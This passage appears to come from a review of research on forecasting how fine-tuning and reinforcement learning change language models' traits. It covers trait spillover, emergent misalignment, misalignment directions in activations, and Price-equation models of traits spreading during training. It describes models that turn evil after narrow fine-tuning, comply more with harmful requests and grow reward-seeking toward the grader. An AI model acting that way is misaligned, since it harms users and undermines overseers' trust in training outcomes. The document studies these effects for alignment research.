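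Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, forecast the spillover without seeing any results. It could read the definitions and test questions for every trait. In eight conditions it also received a theory to reason from, and in two it did not. The theories included the persona selection model, the idea that a model learns the simplest feature that fits its training data, and the idea that traits go together in models as they do in people. The table compares the forecasts by rank correlation, which measures how closely each forecast's ranking of the effects matched the actual ranking.

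| Basis of the forecast | Correlation with the spillover from fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other two models | 0.71 |
| The same model, told in its prompt to show trait A | 0.58 |
| Average effect of training the same model on other traits | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with no theory | about 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with one of eight theories | 0.21 to 0.35 |
| Effect of training the same model on neutral data | 0.34 |
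| The model's own forecast about itself | about 0.24 |

None of the theories clearly improved on Claude's unaided guesses. When the researchers repeated one of the conditions without a theory, the correlation varied between 0.29 and 0.35, and most of the differences between theories are about as large as that variation. Judging roughly by the squared correlation, Claude's best forecasts account for about 12% of the ranking, and the comparison with other models accounts for about 50%.

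The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the stronger forecasts required running many experiments and Claude made its forecasts without any. But one of the stronger forecasts used no information about trait A. It used the average effect of training on other traits, which amounts to forecasting that every fine-tuning run will change a model in the same way. It still did much better than any theory about how trait A relates to trait B. For Qwen3.5-9B, this common change was mostly a return toward the base version. Whichever trait the researchers had targeted, the model claimed more often to be sentient, refused fewer harmful requests and showed less care for the user.

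A poor forecast also doesn't refute the theory behind it, since Claude may have applied the theory badly. The theory about human personality is the easiest to check, because it specifies which traits should move together. Its forecasts correlated with the results at 0.32, and some were badly wrong. Training the models to be cooperative should have made them kinder. Instead, they complied more with harmful requests (by 0.84 on the scale above), became more punitive (0.62) and cared less about users (−0.52). The theory also implies that narcissism and humility are opposites. Training for humility reduced narcissism by about the predicted amount, but training for narcissism left humility almost unchanged.

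The data offer some support for the persona selection model. The researchers looked for groups of traits that rose and fell together and found three, all of which appeared in every model. One group combined narcissism, power-seeking and claims of superintelligence, a type of character that a reader of fiction would recognize. Hunter and colleagues conclude that the theory is right about the general direction but far from a full account, mainly because the training method matters. Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on examples produced rather different spillover from the same target trait (a correlation of 0.42), and the theory doesn't explain why a character should depend on how the model acquired it.

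The models forecast their own changes less well than Claude did at its best, which agrees with Blandfort and Pawar's finding that models have little special knowledge of their own behavior. When asked only whether a trait would go up, go down or stay the same, the models were right 60% of the time and Claude 64%.

These results come from one run per combination of trait, method and model, so some of the individual surprises may be due to chance. The 50 training answers also never displayed one trait alone. A cooperative answer might also be unusually deferential, for example, so some of the apparent spillover may just be the model learning what was in its data.

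### Distance, format and stray words

The content of the training examples may matter less than theories of character suggest. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalization, strongest on questions that resemble the training data. To measure resemblance, they ran the model before any harmful fine-tuning on the training prompts and on 822 questions from real users, and calculated how far each question's activations were from the training prompts' average. GPT-5.4 then rated how evil the fine-tuned model's answers were.

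Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73, so nearby questions tended to get more evil answers. This is impressive for a quantity that researchers can calculate before fine-tuning. But it overstates how well they could predict a single answer, because the correlation is between averages of groups of up to 20 questions, and the researchers reported the layer of each network where it was strongest. With three of the four datasets, nearby questions also tended to be more open-ended, which gives a model more room to be evil. With insecure code, though, open-endedness didn't explain the pattern.

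Li and colleagues consider this to be evidence against the idea that fine-tuning replaces the Assistant with an evil character. They compared fine-tuned models with models prompted to be evil. The average correlation was −0.75 for the fine-tuned models and −0.08 for the prompted ones. The −0.08 is misleading because it combines −0.66 for one model with +0.69 for another, but the two methods still clearly produce different patterns. A supporter of the persona selection model could answer that a character, like a person, may be nastier about medicine than about poetry. The theory would then have to specify where the nastiness will appear, which Li and colleagues already do using distances that don't depend on the idea of a character.

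They also rewrote datasets in a different format while keeping the content. In one, a user asks what music the model likes, and the model praises out-of-tune recorder solos. In the rewritten version, the user asks for a Python function that returns the model's favorite kind of music, and the function returns the same sentence. The code versions produced much less misalignment than the advice versions, and changing the format reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. If only the character's tastes mattered, the format should have made little difference.

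Soligo and colleagues found that models misaligned by different datasets share a single direction in their activations for general misalignment, but Li and colleagues confirmed this only for datasets in similar formats. The directions for medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. For medical advice and insecure code, it was −0.04. Removing the wrong direction can make a model more misaligned. A model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction lowered the rate to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3%.

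All of these figures depend on a language model's ratings of what counts as evil. Li and colleagues compared GPT-5.4's ratings with human ratings of 200 answers and found a correlation of 0.60, about the same as its average agreement with two other language models. They call this reliable, but it leaves a lot of room for disagreement about individual answers. Hunter and colleagues report a correlation of 0.92 between their two judges, but both were language models with the same instructions, and they only spot-checked the scores against human ratings.

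In the hardest test, Li and colleagues took the eight questions from the original work on emergent misalignment and added one or a few random tokens to the end of each. This hardly changes a question's meaning, yet average evilness for the same question varied by 51 to 74 points out of 100, depending on the model. They tried to predict the variation from activations in three ways, and the table shows the correlations.

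| Model and training data | Distance from training data | General misalignment direction | Direction fitted to evilness scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, medical advice | −0.06 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 3, insecure code | −0.10 | −0.06 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3.5, insecure code | −0.12 | 0.69 | 0.75 |

Distance had worked well for different questions, but it showed almost no correlation for paraphrased ones, where a strong negative correlation was expected. The general misalignment direction worked for one model and not for another. Only the fitted direction worked for all three models, and it did somewhat worse on paraphrased questions (0.33 to 0.42). The researchers found that direction using evilness scores from the model after fine-tuning, so it can't forecast whether fine-tuning will make a model misaligned, though it can help predict how a misaligned model will respond to new wording.

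### Selection during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning makes a model's high-scoring answers more common. Traits can therefore spread much as they do under natural selection, even if the reward has nothing to do with them. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) gives an exact formula for this spread.

Let s be the amount of some trait in an answer, such as 1 if the answer agrees with the user's suggestion and 0 if it doesn't, and let T be the average of s over all the answers the model might give. Let ω be an answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The new average of s is the old average of ω × s, and ω itself averages 1, so

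ΔT = E[ωs] − E[s] = Cov(ω, s)

Suppose 40% of a model's answers agree with the user, and a training step makes those answers 10% more likely on average. The share then rises to 44%. This increase of 0.04 equals the covariance between whether an answer agrees with the user and ω, the ratio of the answer's new probability to its old one. If the step also changes how much of the trait a given answer contains (Δs), as can happen with traits measured inside the network, the total change includes a second term, E[ωΔs]. Biologists call this relationship the Price equation.

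Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small version of Qwen2.5 that was learning arithmetic. Each prompt included a suggested answer, which was right 10% of the time in some runs and up to 90% in others. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. They measured how much a wrong suggestion swayed the model, and the equation closely matched how that influence changed over 100 training steps.

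The equation is true by definition for any change in probabilities, so the match isn't a test in Popper's sense. It shows that the researchers estimated the terms accurately from samples. The match isn't a forecast either, because calculating ω requires the model from both before and after the step.

Turning the equation into a forecast requires an assumption about how rewards change probabilities. In GRPO, a common method of reinforcement learning, the model answers each prompt several times. The advantage A of an answer is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose each answer's probability changes in proportion to its own advantage, so that ω = 1 + cA for some constant c. If a fraction π of answers have the trait and their average advantage is Ā, the covariance becomes

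ΔT = cπĀ

Researchers can measure both π and Ā before the step. The formula implies that a trait spreads faster if it is already common and tends to appear in high-scoring answers. It also implies that a trait that never appears can't spread. Applied to the reward itself, the formula gives an increase of cσ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, so progress slows as the answers become closer in quality.

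The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses an equation of this type to forecast the results of reinforcement learning from the state of the model before training. Unlike the Price equation, these forecasts can be wrong. A behavior's initial frequency partly predicted its final frequency, but some behaviors changed dramatically. Including the behavior's advantage under the reward made the predictions more accurate. The researchers fitted the learning constant to a single run and compared predicted with actual gains in reward across 318 runs.

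Its weak point is the assumption that an answer's probability changes only according to that answer's own score. A network uses the same weights for every answer, so reinforcing one answer also changes the probability of others, including answers to questions that never came up in training. Emergent misalignment is an extreme case. The Price equation would still hold for a model's answers about world domination, but nobody could have worked out ω for those answers from scores on medical questions. Forecasting it would require a theory of generalization, and Hunter and colleagues' results suggest that no available theory is good enough.

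Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) examines which training pressures make a trait more common. Teun van der Weij and others, from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a quantitative framework for describing these pressures. They hope measurements will give researchers common ground for comparing and testing the qualitative arguments that now dominate the subject.

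*Physics of RL* hypothesizes that reinforcement learning on a wider variety of tasks makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In a simplified model of why this might happen, each training step multiplies the weight of any strategy that succeeds on the current task by 1.1. After 100 steps on a single task, a trick specific to that task and a general reward-seeking strategy have both grown by a factor of 1.1^100, so whichever was more common at the start remains so. If the 100 steps are instead split evenly among ten tasks, each with its own trick, each trick grows by a factor of only 1.1^10, or about 2.6, while reward-seeking still grows by 1.1^100, or about 13,800. Even if reward-seeking started out a thousand times rarer than each trick, it would end up about five times as common.

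In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, too, enough variety makes reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out rare, and the rarer it is, the more variety this takes. The simplified calculation assumes that a model can seek reward equally well on every task, and that a strategy that succeeds on one task gains weight on all of them. The second is again an assumption about generalization, since a real model might learn to think about the grader only in programming tasks.

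Højmark and colleagues found that reward-seeking increased during o3's training, but this doesn't test the hypothesis about variety because all the checkpoints came from one run. A proper test would compare several runs that used the same amount of compute but different numbers of tasks.
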